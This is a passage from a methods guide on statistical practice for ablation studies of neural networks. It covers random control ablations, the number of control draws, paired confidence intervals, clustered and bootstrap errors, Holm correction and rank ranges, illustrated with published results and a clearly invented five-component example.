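MambaVision-T, the smallest model, has a baseline score of 82.19%. Removing L2B4, an attention block, lowers the score by 1.13 points. This is almost twice the next largest drop among the twelve blocks tested, so an ordinary ablation table would rank L2B4 first. Shuffled disturbances at the same place lower the score by 1.29 points on average, so the content effect is 1.13 − 1.29 = −0.16 points. Sign-flipped disturbances lower it by 1.35 points. Neither difference remains significant after correction for testing twelve blocks. The single-block ablation therefore gives no evidence that the model depends on what L2B4 in particular computes.

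L2B4 ranks first partly because replacing its output with the mean causes the largest disturbance of any block, at 30% of the size of the signal the output is added to. It also sits in a sensitive part of the network. Kousar and Zia compared two blocks with disturbances of about 19%, and found that ablating the attention block L2B5 lowered the result by 0.58 points, while ablating the Mamba block L2B1 lowered it by only 0.08. They can't tell whether block type or position causes the difference, because the Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage.

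Another attention block, L3B3, shows the opposite pattern. Removing it causes a drop of only 0.23 points, which ranks eighth of twelve, but its shuffled control causes a drop of 0.04. Its content effect of +0.19 is the only one in MambaVision-T that remains significant after correction.

#### Comparison with the attention-only models

| | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.19% | 81.37% | 79.85% |
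| Average damage from removing one block (points) | 0.34 | 1.66 | 2.10 |
| Blocks with a significant content effect | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Largest significant positive effect (points) | +0.19 | +1.01 | +4.22 |
| Largest significant negative effect (points) | none | −1.25 | −8.75 |
| Content effects relative to damage | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

The attention-only models show that the method can find specific effects. In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real ablation caused a 9.66-point drop and the control a 5.44-point drop. But a control can also go wrong. In the first layer, the real ablation caused a 1.36-point drop and the shuffled control a 10.11-point drop, possibly because shuffling moved large values into channels where later layers normally receive small values. In MambaVision-T, sign-flipping gave nearly the same results as shuffling, so this problem doesn't explain the small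 content effects there. Averaged over the model's twelve blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, within the margin that Kousar and Zia had set for calling it negligible.

However, the damage from removing a block limits the size of its content effect. If removing a block lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, its content effect can't be 1 point unless its control improves accuracy. Removing a MambaVision block does little damage, so the content effects were bound to be small in points.

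Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage, using root-mean-square values and correcting for sampling noise. A ratio of 0 means that the controls reproduce the damage from removing each block, and 1 means that the content effects are as large as the damage. MambaVision-T (0.20) is close to Swin-T (0.24), and the two larger MambaVision models score 0.42 and 0.25. MambaVision differs mainly in how well it tolerates the loss of any one block. However, removing all the attention blocks together did far more damage than matched controls, and some measures other than accuracy showed small block-specific effects.

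### How many control draws are enough

The estimate from a random control depends on which random draw is used. With one shuffled order, three blocks in the largest MambaVision model appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten, the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09. In Swin-T's first block, the estimate dropped from 1.65 points to 0.32, because the damage varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points.

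Xu found a more extreme case. The original study had used one random set of heads for each control. In one test on the language model Pythia 1B, removing the random heads raised accuracy on the token-pair task from 4.05% to 36.05%. Xu then repeated that test with eight new random sets in each of three models:

| Model | Baseline | Original control draw | Average of eight new draws | Range of new draws |
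|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The original Pythia draw was higher than all eight new ones, and Xu could not find a consistent mechanism behind the jump. In OLMo 1B, one draw would have been enough. Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small and in the expected direction. This rule is weak because researchers must judge the size of the effect from the same draw they are checking. A different first draw in Pythia 1B could have landed near the baseline and hidden the problem, so several draws are safer in every case.

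The number of control draws needed depends on the claim. If the claim is about the average damage from controls, the standard error across draws shows whether there are enough. In MambaVision-T, the standard deviation was at most 0.08 points per block, so ten draws estimate the average to within about 0.05 points. In Pythia 1B, it was 8.2 points, so eight draws leave an uncertainty of about 6 points either way. Reducing that to 1 point would take around 270 draws.

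A claim that ablating a component does more damage than ablating random ones needs a different calculation, which Phipson and Smyth (2010) give in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If *b* of *m* control draws do at least as much damage as the real ablation, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the component were no different from a random draw. In that case, the real ablation would be equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first by chance with probability 1/(*m* + 1).

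Ten draws therefore can't give a *p*-value below 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. If a study tests five components and divides the usual 0.05 limit by five to allow for the repeated testing, it needs 99 draws for each component. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 random directions per control and presented its comparison with the most extreme of them as descriptive, not as a significance test.

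Suppose the five components in the invented study are equally large groups of attention heads, and the researchers also remove 19 random groups of that size. Removing a random group lowers the score by 2.4 points on average, and the two largest drops are 5.2 and 4.4 points. No random group matches A's drop of 12.0 points, so A's *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05. One exceeds B's drop of 5.0, so B's *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Two exceed C's drop of 4.0, so C's is 3/20, or 0.15. B and C both cause larger drops than the average random group, but 19 random groups are too few to rule out chance.

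Even hundreds of random draws may not give a stable estimate of the controls' spread. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, switched off the neurons that respond to particular Python constructs in a code model and compared the effect with that of switching off random sets of equal size. The spread kept growing as Wilam added draws, because a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relied on heavily. In such cases, a statement like "three standard deviations worse than the controls" is unreliable, and it is better to report where the real ablation ranks among the controls. For 8 of 16 constructs in the fully trained model, the real ablation did more damage than any of the 320 random sets, so each of the 8 has a *p*-value of 1/321 before correction for multiple tests.

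On this evidence, ten draws are a reasonable minimum for estimating an average when the controls agree closely, and 19 are the minimum for a claim at the 5% level about one component. Running this many is usually practical when the network is already trained. Kousar and Zia's smallest model needed about two minutes to process all 50,000 images. In a retraining study, each draw requires a full training run, so researchers may manage only two or three. They should then report every control score and leave out the *p*-value.

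### What a control does not rule out

A control rules out only explanations based on properties it shares with the real ablation. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbance has the same size and location as the real one but a different direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the real disturbance's direction, that sensitivity counts as an effect of content.

A random direction may also be one that the model hardly uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from a model during training and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. The model's internal signal has 5,120 dimensions, so a few random directions capture very little of its activity. The study acknowledges that its control can't show whether these particular directions matter or whether removing any heavily used directions would have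 the same effect. It also used the same random set in all three training runs, so the control tested only one random draw.

Some controls lower a model's performance themselves. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a table's column names along with its data. Researchers often test the value of the names by shuffling them, but a wrong name can mislead a model more than a missing one. On a credit dataset, one model's AUROC (or ROC AUC, here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.066 higher with the right names than with shuffled ones, but 0.003 lower than with neutral placeholders. The apparent benefit of the right names came entirely from the damage done by the shuffled ones. Irrelevant search results could mislead an agent in the same way.

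Sheem and colleagues conclude that claiming a component is useful requires a comparison that removes the component, preserves all other information and its format, and leaves the model and training unchanged. They checked 18 published claims of this kind and found only one with a comparison that clearly met all three conditions.

Random controls can also include components that do the same job as the ones under test. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing Xu's four chosen heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 1.30%. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in those layers with related functions. If so, the control understates how specific the chosen heads are to the task, though they may not be the only heads in the model that serve it.

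A difference from the average control does not show that a component is the only one that matters. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined which parts of a model's weights carried the gains from medical training, using ten random draws for each kind of control. Several random selections produced results close to those of the chosen parts. The paper therefore claims that the chosen parts are partly sufficient for the gains, not that the gains are located only there.

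## Putting error bars on each effect

Each effect is a difference between two scores, so it needs its own interval in addition to the baseline's. When both versions answer the same questions, the width of the effect's interval depends on how many answers changed.

### From changed answers to an interval

Each question gets a value of 1 if removing the component turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The effect is the average of these values, (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, *b* is the number of right answers lost, and *c* is the number gained.

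The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every changed answer has a square of 1, whichever way it changed, so the average square is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Dividing the variance by *n* gives the variance of the effect:

variance of the effect = [(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*

In the invented study, removing B loses 40 correct answers and gains 15 out of 500. The effect is a net loss of 25/500 = 0.05, or 5.0 points. The share of answers that changed is 55/500 = 0.11, so the variance of the effect is (0.11 − 0.05²)/500 = 0.000215. Its square root is the standard error, 0.0147, or 1.47 points. The 95% interval is 5.0 ± 1.96 × 1.47, or 2.1 to 7.9 points.

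The two scores aren't independent, because both versions get the same 360 questions right and the same 85 wrong. An unusually easy or hard set of questions would move both scores together, and most of that shift would cancel in the difference. If the researcher instead treated 80.0% and 75.0% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, their variances would add up to (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25)/500 = 0.000695, and the interval would become −0.2 to 10.2. That interval includes zero, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the data don't establish the sign of B's effect.

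Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-example differences in score, divided by √*n*. This formula works even when scores aren't just right or wrong. Miller also suggests reporting the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.69 for B.

| Component removed (invented data) | Answers changed | Effect (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
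|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 to 15.3 |
| B | 55 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| C | 52 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| D | 24 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.7 |
| E | 21 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −2.4 to 1.2 |

With 25 answers lost and none gained, B's effect would still be 5.0 points, but its interval would narrow to 3.1 to 6.9. With 125 lost and 100 gained, the interval would widen to −0.9 to 10.9, which is wider than the unpaired interval because the two versions would tend to succeed on different questions.

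The intervals for D and E include zero. When D was removed, 14 answers got worse and 10 got better. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least that uneven 54% of the time, and this comparison is called the sign test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same variance formula from counts of wins and losses and shows that it gives practically the same answer as the sign test.

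Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the 5% level, it needs about 7.85 × *V*/δ² questions, where *V* is the variance of the per-question differences. If removing D changes 4.8% of answers and its true effect is 0.8 points, the study needs about 5,900 questions, nearly twelve times as many as it has.

If a paper omits the counts, readers can still roughly estimate the uncertainty. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, which is 1.8 points for the invented baseline. By that rule, every effect is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. This estimate is precise enough to show that A's effect is real and that D's and E's may not be. The rule overstates the uncertainty for all five components here, because it comes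 from pairs of different models, and an ablated system is often more similar to the intact one than two different models are to each other.

### What the interval covers and what it misses

A paired interval accounts for anything that varies independently from question to question, but not for anything that all the questions share. For example, all 500 answers from a trained network depend on the same training run, and under mean ablation they also depend on the same set of averages.

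Krishnamachari defines the unit of analysis as the thing that an experiment independently repeats. Counting 500 answers from one network as 500 training experiments is pseudoreplication, as is counting the student's million packets from one simulation as independent repeats. Asking more questions doesn't fix the problem, because every answer still comes from the same training run.

The right unit depends on the claim:

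| Claim about component B | What the study has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This trained network relies on B for questions like these | Questions |
| The same holds whichever random replacement value the researcher draws | Questions and replacement draws |
| Training without B produces a worse system | Training runs and questions |
| This agent does tasks of this kind worse without B | Tasks, and preferably several attempts at each |
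| This system does worse without B on exactly these 500 questions | Sampled answers, if the system's answers vary |

The last claim is narrow but sometimes reasonable. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where nobody needs to generalise beyond the list. If the system also gives the same answer every time, the effect on those questions has no sampling error.

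The paired interval includes variation from replacement draws if resample ablation draws a new input for each question, but not if the researcher uses one draw for the whole test, because every question then shares it. Xu's random sets of attention heads in Pythia 1B show how much a shared draw can matter. With 2,000 test sequences, an interval around the highest score would extend only about 2 points either way, yet the scores for different sets were up to 28 points apart.

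### Repeating the training

In 2021, many researchers who reported variation at all measured it by training the same network a few times from different starting weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published that year, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues checked whether that was enough. They used two image tasks, two text tasks and one task of predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they ran the training 200 times, varying only that source.

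Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the search for good training settings. Error bars based only on new starting weights therefore left out the largest source of variation. On the two benchmarks whose published history Bouthillier and colleagues plotted, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one record to the next.

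They recommend changing as many sources of variation as possible in every repeat, so that each run gets new starting weights, a new data order, a new split of the data into training and test sets and, ideally, a new search for settings. They found that running the search, which takes the most computation, only once while varying everything else came close to the ideal procedure with 51 times less computation.

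The variation from resampling data was also close to what the formula √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] predicts from the size of the test set alone. So a paired interval over questions already accounts for much of the largest source of variation, and repeated training runs are needed to account for the rest.

Suppose the invented study is a retraining study, and the researcher repeats it with four more seeds, each time training both the intact system and the version without B. The five effects of removing B are 5.0, 8.4, 2.6, 1.8 and 7.2 points. Their average is 5.0, their standard deviation is 2.8 and their standard error is 2.8/√5 = 1.3.

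With so few runs, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is too narrow, because the standard deviation is only a rough estimate. If the effects are roughly normal, Student's *t* distribution gives the right multiplier, which is 2.78 for five runs, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. With five runs, the interval for B is 1.5 to 8.5 points, instead of the 2.5 to 7.5 that 1.96 would give. Krishnamachari treats ten runs as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable. A study with only two or three runs should just report the effect from each run.

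If a shared seed gives both versions the same data order or the same split, the researcher should compare them seed by seed. This removes some of the luck from the comparison, as testing both versions on the same questions does. It helps less with starting weights, because removing a layer usually changes which random numbers the remaining layers receive.

### Sampled answers

A language model that samples its words can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If it answers each question once, the paired interval already includes this variation, since each answer is a separate draw. Extra attempts at each question make the interval narrower.

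Miller splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others, and variance from the sampling of answers. Averaging *K* answers to each question divides the sampling variance by *K*. In his example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and sampling causes twice as much variance as the choice of questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The researcher has to calculate the standard error from each question's average score, because treating four answers to each of 500 questions as 2,000 independent results would be pseudoreplication again.

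Miller's paper left open how much this helps with real models. Wang measured it and found that, in paired comparisons, answer sampling usually contributes more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two training runs from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 12 points with an unpaired comparison to 8 with a paired one, and to between 2 and 4 with a paired comparison that also averages repeated answers. An agent with and without one module is a similarly close pair, so repeated attempts at each task are likely to be worthwhile.

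An error bar based only on the scatter between repeated runs on the same questions is incomplete, because it leaves out the variation from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers exactly, so that rerunning the test shows no variation, a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the standard deviation of each score is 5 questions.

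Miller advises against removing sampling noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In one example, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that sampling noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature also means that the study ablates a different system from the one people use.

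### Combining the sources

If a retraining study wants to generalise to new runs and new questions, its interval has to include both sources. A simple approach is to calculate two standard errors and add their squares:

total standard error = √(SE_runs² + SE_questions²)

SE_runs comes from the effects of the separate training runs, as above. For SE_questions, the researcher averages each question's change over all the runs and applies the paired formula to those averages. In the invented study, SE_runs is 1.27 points, so if SE_questions is 1.1 points, the total standard error is √(1.27² + 1.1²) = 1.68 points. A multiplier of about 2.2 is appropriate with so few runs, and it gives an interval of 1.3 to 8.7 points.

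This method makes the interval slightly too wide, because some questions respond to the ablation in one run but not in another, and that variation contributes to both standard errors. Comparing the two standard errors also shows whether more runs or more questions would help. With 1.27 from the runs and 1.1 from the questions, doubling only the number of questions would reduce the total to at best √(1.27² + 0.78²) = 1.49.

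A mixed-effects model handles more complicated designs. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, fit one to the scores of several trained versions of two systems on the same test sentences. The model adjusts for each sentence's difficulty, so that repeated measurements of one sentence don't count as separate sentences. It can estimate how much of the variance comes from the sentences and how much from the training settings. In an ablation study, the two systems would be the intact one and the one without the component. The model then also needs a term for each training run, or it will again treat the answers from one run as independent evidence about training.

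### Questions that come in groups

The paired formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If an ablation harms the system's reading of a passage, the system may answer every question about that passage wrong.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The researcher subtracts the average change from each question's change, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, with that root then divided by *n*. If changes within a group tend to be similar, the deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On three tests of Anthropic models, the clustered standard error of a score was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one.

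When the groups are of equal size, multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives about the same result, where *m* is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Suppose the 500 invented questions were 100 passages with five questions each, and the changes within a passage had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 2.2 and the standard errors by a factor of 1.48. B's interval would widen to 0.7 to 9.3, and C's to −0.2 to 8.2, so the study could no longer rule out that C has no effect.

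Clustered error bars need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to match, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, still well below 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. On SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole code repositories failed completely when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

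Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the intervals by the square root of the factor above. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests when the score was the share of single attempts that succeeded. Coverage reached only 76% on the ten-template test when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. These results are for single scores, whereas an ablation study would need ρ for the changes in answers, which may cluster more or less than the answers do.

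### The bootstrap and small samples

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. For B, the researcher draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and keeps each question's two results together. The effect on this new set will differ slightly from 5.0. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the effects as the interval.

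For a plain difference in accuracy, the bootstrap gives about the same answer as the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary. It is more useful when the result is not a simple average. For example, A's loss of 22% of the distance to the floor is one estimate divided by another, and the bootstrap handles this ratio without a new derivation. The resampled units have to match the unit of analysis, so the researcher resamples whole passages if the questions come in groups, and whole training runs if the claim is about training.

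Resampling with the bootstrap can't make up for a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise Miller's reliance on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem covered the true score 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse for smaller tests and for paired and grouped comparisons. Bootstrap intervals also covered the true score too rarely.

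The ordinary formula can also give impossible answers. A system that gets 19 of 20 questions right has an interval of 85% to 105%, and one that gets all 20 right has an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. For the invented baseline of 400 out of 500 it gives 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as the ordinary interval.

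For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a range of plausible scores and narrows it using the data. In their simulations, it came closest to the stated coverage. The simulated scores followed the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which gave it an advantage, but it generally did no worse than the ordinary method when they changed that distribution. Wang thinks the errors at 100 questions matter only for very small *p*-values. Nobody in this dispute objects to the ordinary formula for tests with thousands of questions.

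The reliability of an ablation's error bar depends on the number of changed answers as well as the number of questions. If an ablation changes none of 50 answers, the paired formula gives an effect of 0 and a standard error of 0, which looks like proof that the component is useless. But an ablation that changes 5.8% of answers overall would still change none in a sample of 50 about one time in 20. When only a few answers change, it is best to report *b* and *c* and use the exact sign test or the Bayesian method.

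### Labelling the bars

The error bar on B's 5.0-point effect could extend 33 points either way if it shows the standard deviation of the changes on single questions, 1.5 points if it shows the standard error, or 2.9 points if it shows the 95% interval.

Arawjo (2026) reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies that draw error bars mostly use one standard error. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. He recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals. But two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006, so readers who look for overlap will miss real differences. In an ablation study, the simplest fix is to plot each effect with its paired interval, next to a line at zero.

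The checklist of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, which *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reproduces, asks authors to state what kind of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It also warns against symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. For B, one line is enough:

> 5.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9; paired over 500 independent questions; one trained network, one answer per question).

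### When the spread is the finding

A narrow interval around an average doesn't show whether a component matters slightly for every input or a great deal for a few. Suppose a test has 20 questions about dates, and removing a component turns all 20 answers from right to wrong and changes nothing else. The average effect is 4.0 points, the same as C's, but the effect on date questions is 100 points.

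Authors can find such cases by sorting the changed answers by question type. If they score each answer on a scale, such as the probability the model assigns to the right option, they can also plot the effect on each example or report the median and the extremes. Hagmann and colleagues add properties of the test sentences, such as readability or word rarity, to their statistical model and test whether the difference between systems depends on them. If authors notice a pattern only after looking at the lost answers, they need new questions to confirm it, because some group will usually stand out by chance.

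An average effect can also be small because gains and losses mostly cancel. Removing D changes 24 answers, for a net loss of four. This is ordinary sampling noise if two runs of the intact system also differ on about 24 answers. But if the intact system always repeats its answers, D affects 24 questions, and it would be wrong to report it as inactive.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of spread inside language models. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the signal carried by each connection between components with the signal from an altered prompt, and measured the exact effect for each prompt separately. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. Most researchers use a faster estimate based on gradients because exact measurement is slow, and with that method the standard deviation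 often exceeded the average.

To test whether this spread affects the circuits that researchers report, they then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time with a fast method. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing this overlap with every circuit, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

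An average can be reliable even when the effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the average, 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate that average to within about 3%. The circuits are less stable, partly because the fast methods add noise and partly because the search uses a cut-off, so a tiny change in score can add or remove a connection near it. Entirely new sets of prompts gave a higher overlap (0.790) than resampling the old ones (0.561), although new prompts should bring at least as much sampling noise. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect how the resampling worked. The exact measurements also cover only one small model and two tasks.

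Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some variation between prompts is harmless. They studied a circuit's error in reproducing the full model's behaviour on a single prompt, rather than the effects of single connections. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had found that this error varies enormously between prompts even when the circuit does well on average. The usual measure is |1 − *Q*_circuit/*Q*_model|, where *Q* is how far the output shifts between the altered prompt and the original one.

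Dividing by the full model's shift inflates small gaps when that shift is close to zero. If the model shifts by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.54, the error is 0.08. If they shift by 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04 but the error is 4. In Wu and colleagues' data, the extreme errors came from prompts on which the full model barely responded, while the raw gap tended to be larger on prompts with a strong response. Relative effects have the same problem when the baseline is close to the floor, so authors should look at the raw differences before describing a component as erratic.

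This argument doesn't account for the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured, since they didn't divide each prompt's effect by the model's response to that prompt. Wu and colleagues address the unstable circuits separately, with a new way of scoring connections. When they drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, the circuits found with the new method overlapped at least as much as those found with the standard fast method.

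They also found differences between prompts that better scoring can't remove. On a task where GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject, sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Averaging over both groups would make a connection that is essential for one and irrelevant to the other look moderately important, and adding prompts would make the average more precise without correcting this.

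## Ranking the components

An ablation table should list every component the researchers tested, sorted from the largest loss to the largest gain. In the invented study, the order is A (12.0 points), B (5.0), C (4.0), D (0.8) and E (−0.6). If the components also have a natural order, such as the layers of a network, a separate chart can show that order.

Leaving D and E out of the table would remove evidence. Rows near zero show how far scores move when a removal makes little difference. A negative effect may mean the component is worth deleting, or it may be noise, and noise of the same size could be inflating the positive effects. Readers also need to know how many components the authors tested, because one significant effect is good evidence if they tested only that component, but weak evidence if they tested fifty and left out the rest.

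### Testing many components at once

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered for a task and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 7 heads (0.05 × 144) would still appear significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 99.9%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, *m*. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first *p*-value above its limit, and that component and all later ones count as unresolved.

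For the invented study, the *p*-values come from the sign test on the changed answers:

| Component removed (invented data) | Answers lost and gained | *p*-value | Holm limit | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 and 10 | < 0.001 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | < 0.001 |
| B | 40 and 15 | 0.001 | 0.05/4 = 0.013 | 0.004 |
| C | 36 and 16 | 0.008 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 0.02 |
| D | 14 and 10 | 0.54 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 1.00 |
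| E | 9 and 12 | 0.66 | not reached | 1.00 |

A, B and C remain significant after the correction. Each adjusted *p*-value is the original multiplied by the number of tests still in the list, capped at 1 and never lower than the adjusted value above it. Readers can therefore compare it directly with 0.05.

Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Suppose *k* of the components have no effect. When the method first flags one of them, all *k* are still in the list, so the limit is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of their *p*-values falls below 0.05/*k* is at most *k* × 0.05/*k*, which is 5%. The tests don't need to be independent for this to hold, which matters because all the ablated versions answer the same questions.

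The correction is strict when there are many components. For 144 heads, the first limit is 0.00035. To meet it under the sign test, a head would need at least 13 changed answers, all in the same direction. A *p*-value based on random control ablations would need at least 2,879 draws. Researchers who only want a shortlist for further study can use the looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged components. With either method, they have to count every test they ran, including those they left out of the paper.

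### From separate effects to an order

Holm's method shows which effects differ from zero. A sorted list also implies that the effects differ from one another, which requires a separate test.

In the invented study, B outranks C by 1.0 point, because the version without B gets 375 questions right and the version without C gets 380. Exactly one of the two versions is right on 45 questions, the version without C on 25 and the version without B on 20. The paired formula gives the gap a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval of −1.6 to 3.6. The interval includes zero, so either component could matter more. If the true gap is 1.0 point, a study would need about 7,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

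Comparing the separate intervals for B (2.1 to 7.9) and C (1.2 to 6.8) is less informative than this test. Removing B and removing C change 31 of the same answers, so the two effects are not independent, and treating them as if they were would widen the interval for the difference to between −3.0 and 5.0.

It's also a mistake to conclude that C matters more than D because C's effect is significant and D's isn't. That conclusion needs a test of the difference too. Suppose A differs from every other component with a *p*-value below 0.001, and the other pairs compare as follows:

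| Pair (invented data) | Difference in effect (points) | Questions favouring each order | 95% interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 1.0 | 25 and 20 | −1.6 to 3.6 | 0.55 |
| B over D | 4.2 | 36 and 15 | 1.4 to 7.0 | 0.005 |
| B over E | 5.6 | 44 and 16 | 2.6 to 8.6 | < 0.001 |
| C over D | 3.2 | 36 and 20 | 0.3 to 6.1 | 0.04 |
| C over E | 4.6 | 40 and 17 | 1.7 to 7.5 | 0.003 |
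| D over E | 1.4 | 20 and 13 | −0.8 to 3.6 | 0.30 |

Five components make ten pairs, so these tests also need a correction. C over D has the eighth-smallest *p*-value, which Holm's method requires to be below 0.05/3 = 0.017. It is not, so three pairs remain unresolved: B and C, C and D, and D and E.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Much of the statistical work on ranking under uncertainty concerns schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* discusses the statistical issues in comparing such institutions, including the need to account for uncertainty. An ablation study can likewise report a range of ranks for each component.

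Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build such ranges from corrected paired tests. When *N* components are ranked by effect, a component's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of components with significantly larger effects, and its worst is *N* minus the number with significantly smaller effects. Only A has a significantly larger effect than C, and only E has a significantly smaller one, so C's rank lies between 2 and 4.

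| Component (invented data) | Observed rank | Range from corrected paired tests | Range from the ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| C | 3 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| D | 4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| E | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The paired tests don't distinguish C from either B or D, but they do distinguish B from D, so the components don't fall into separate groups of ties. A range for each component shows this better than a single line drawn across the table.

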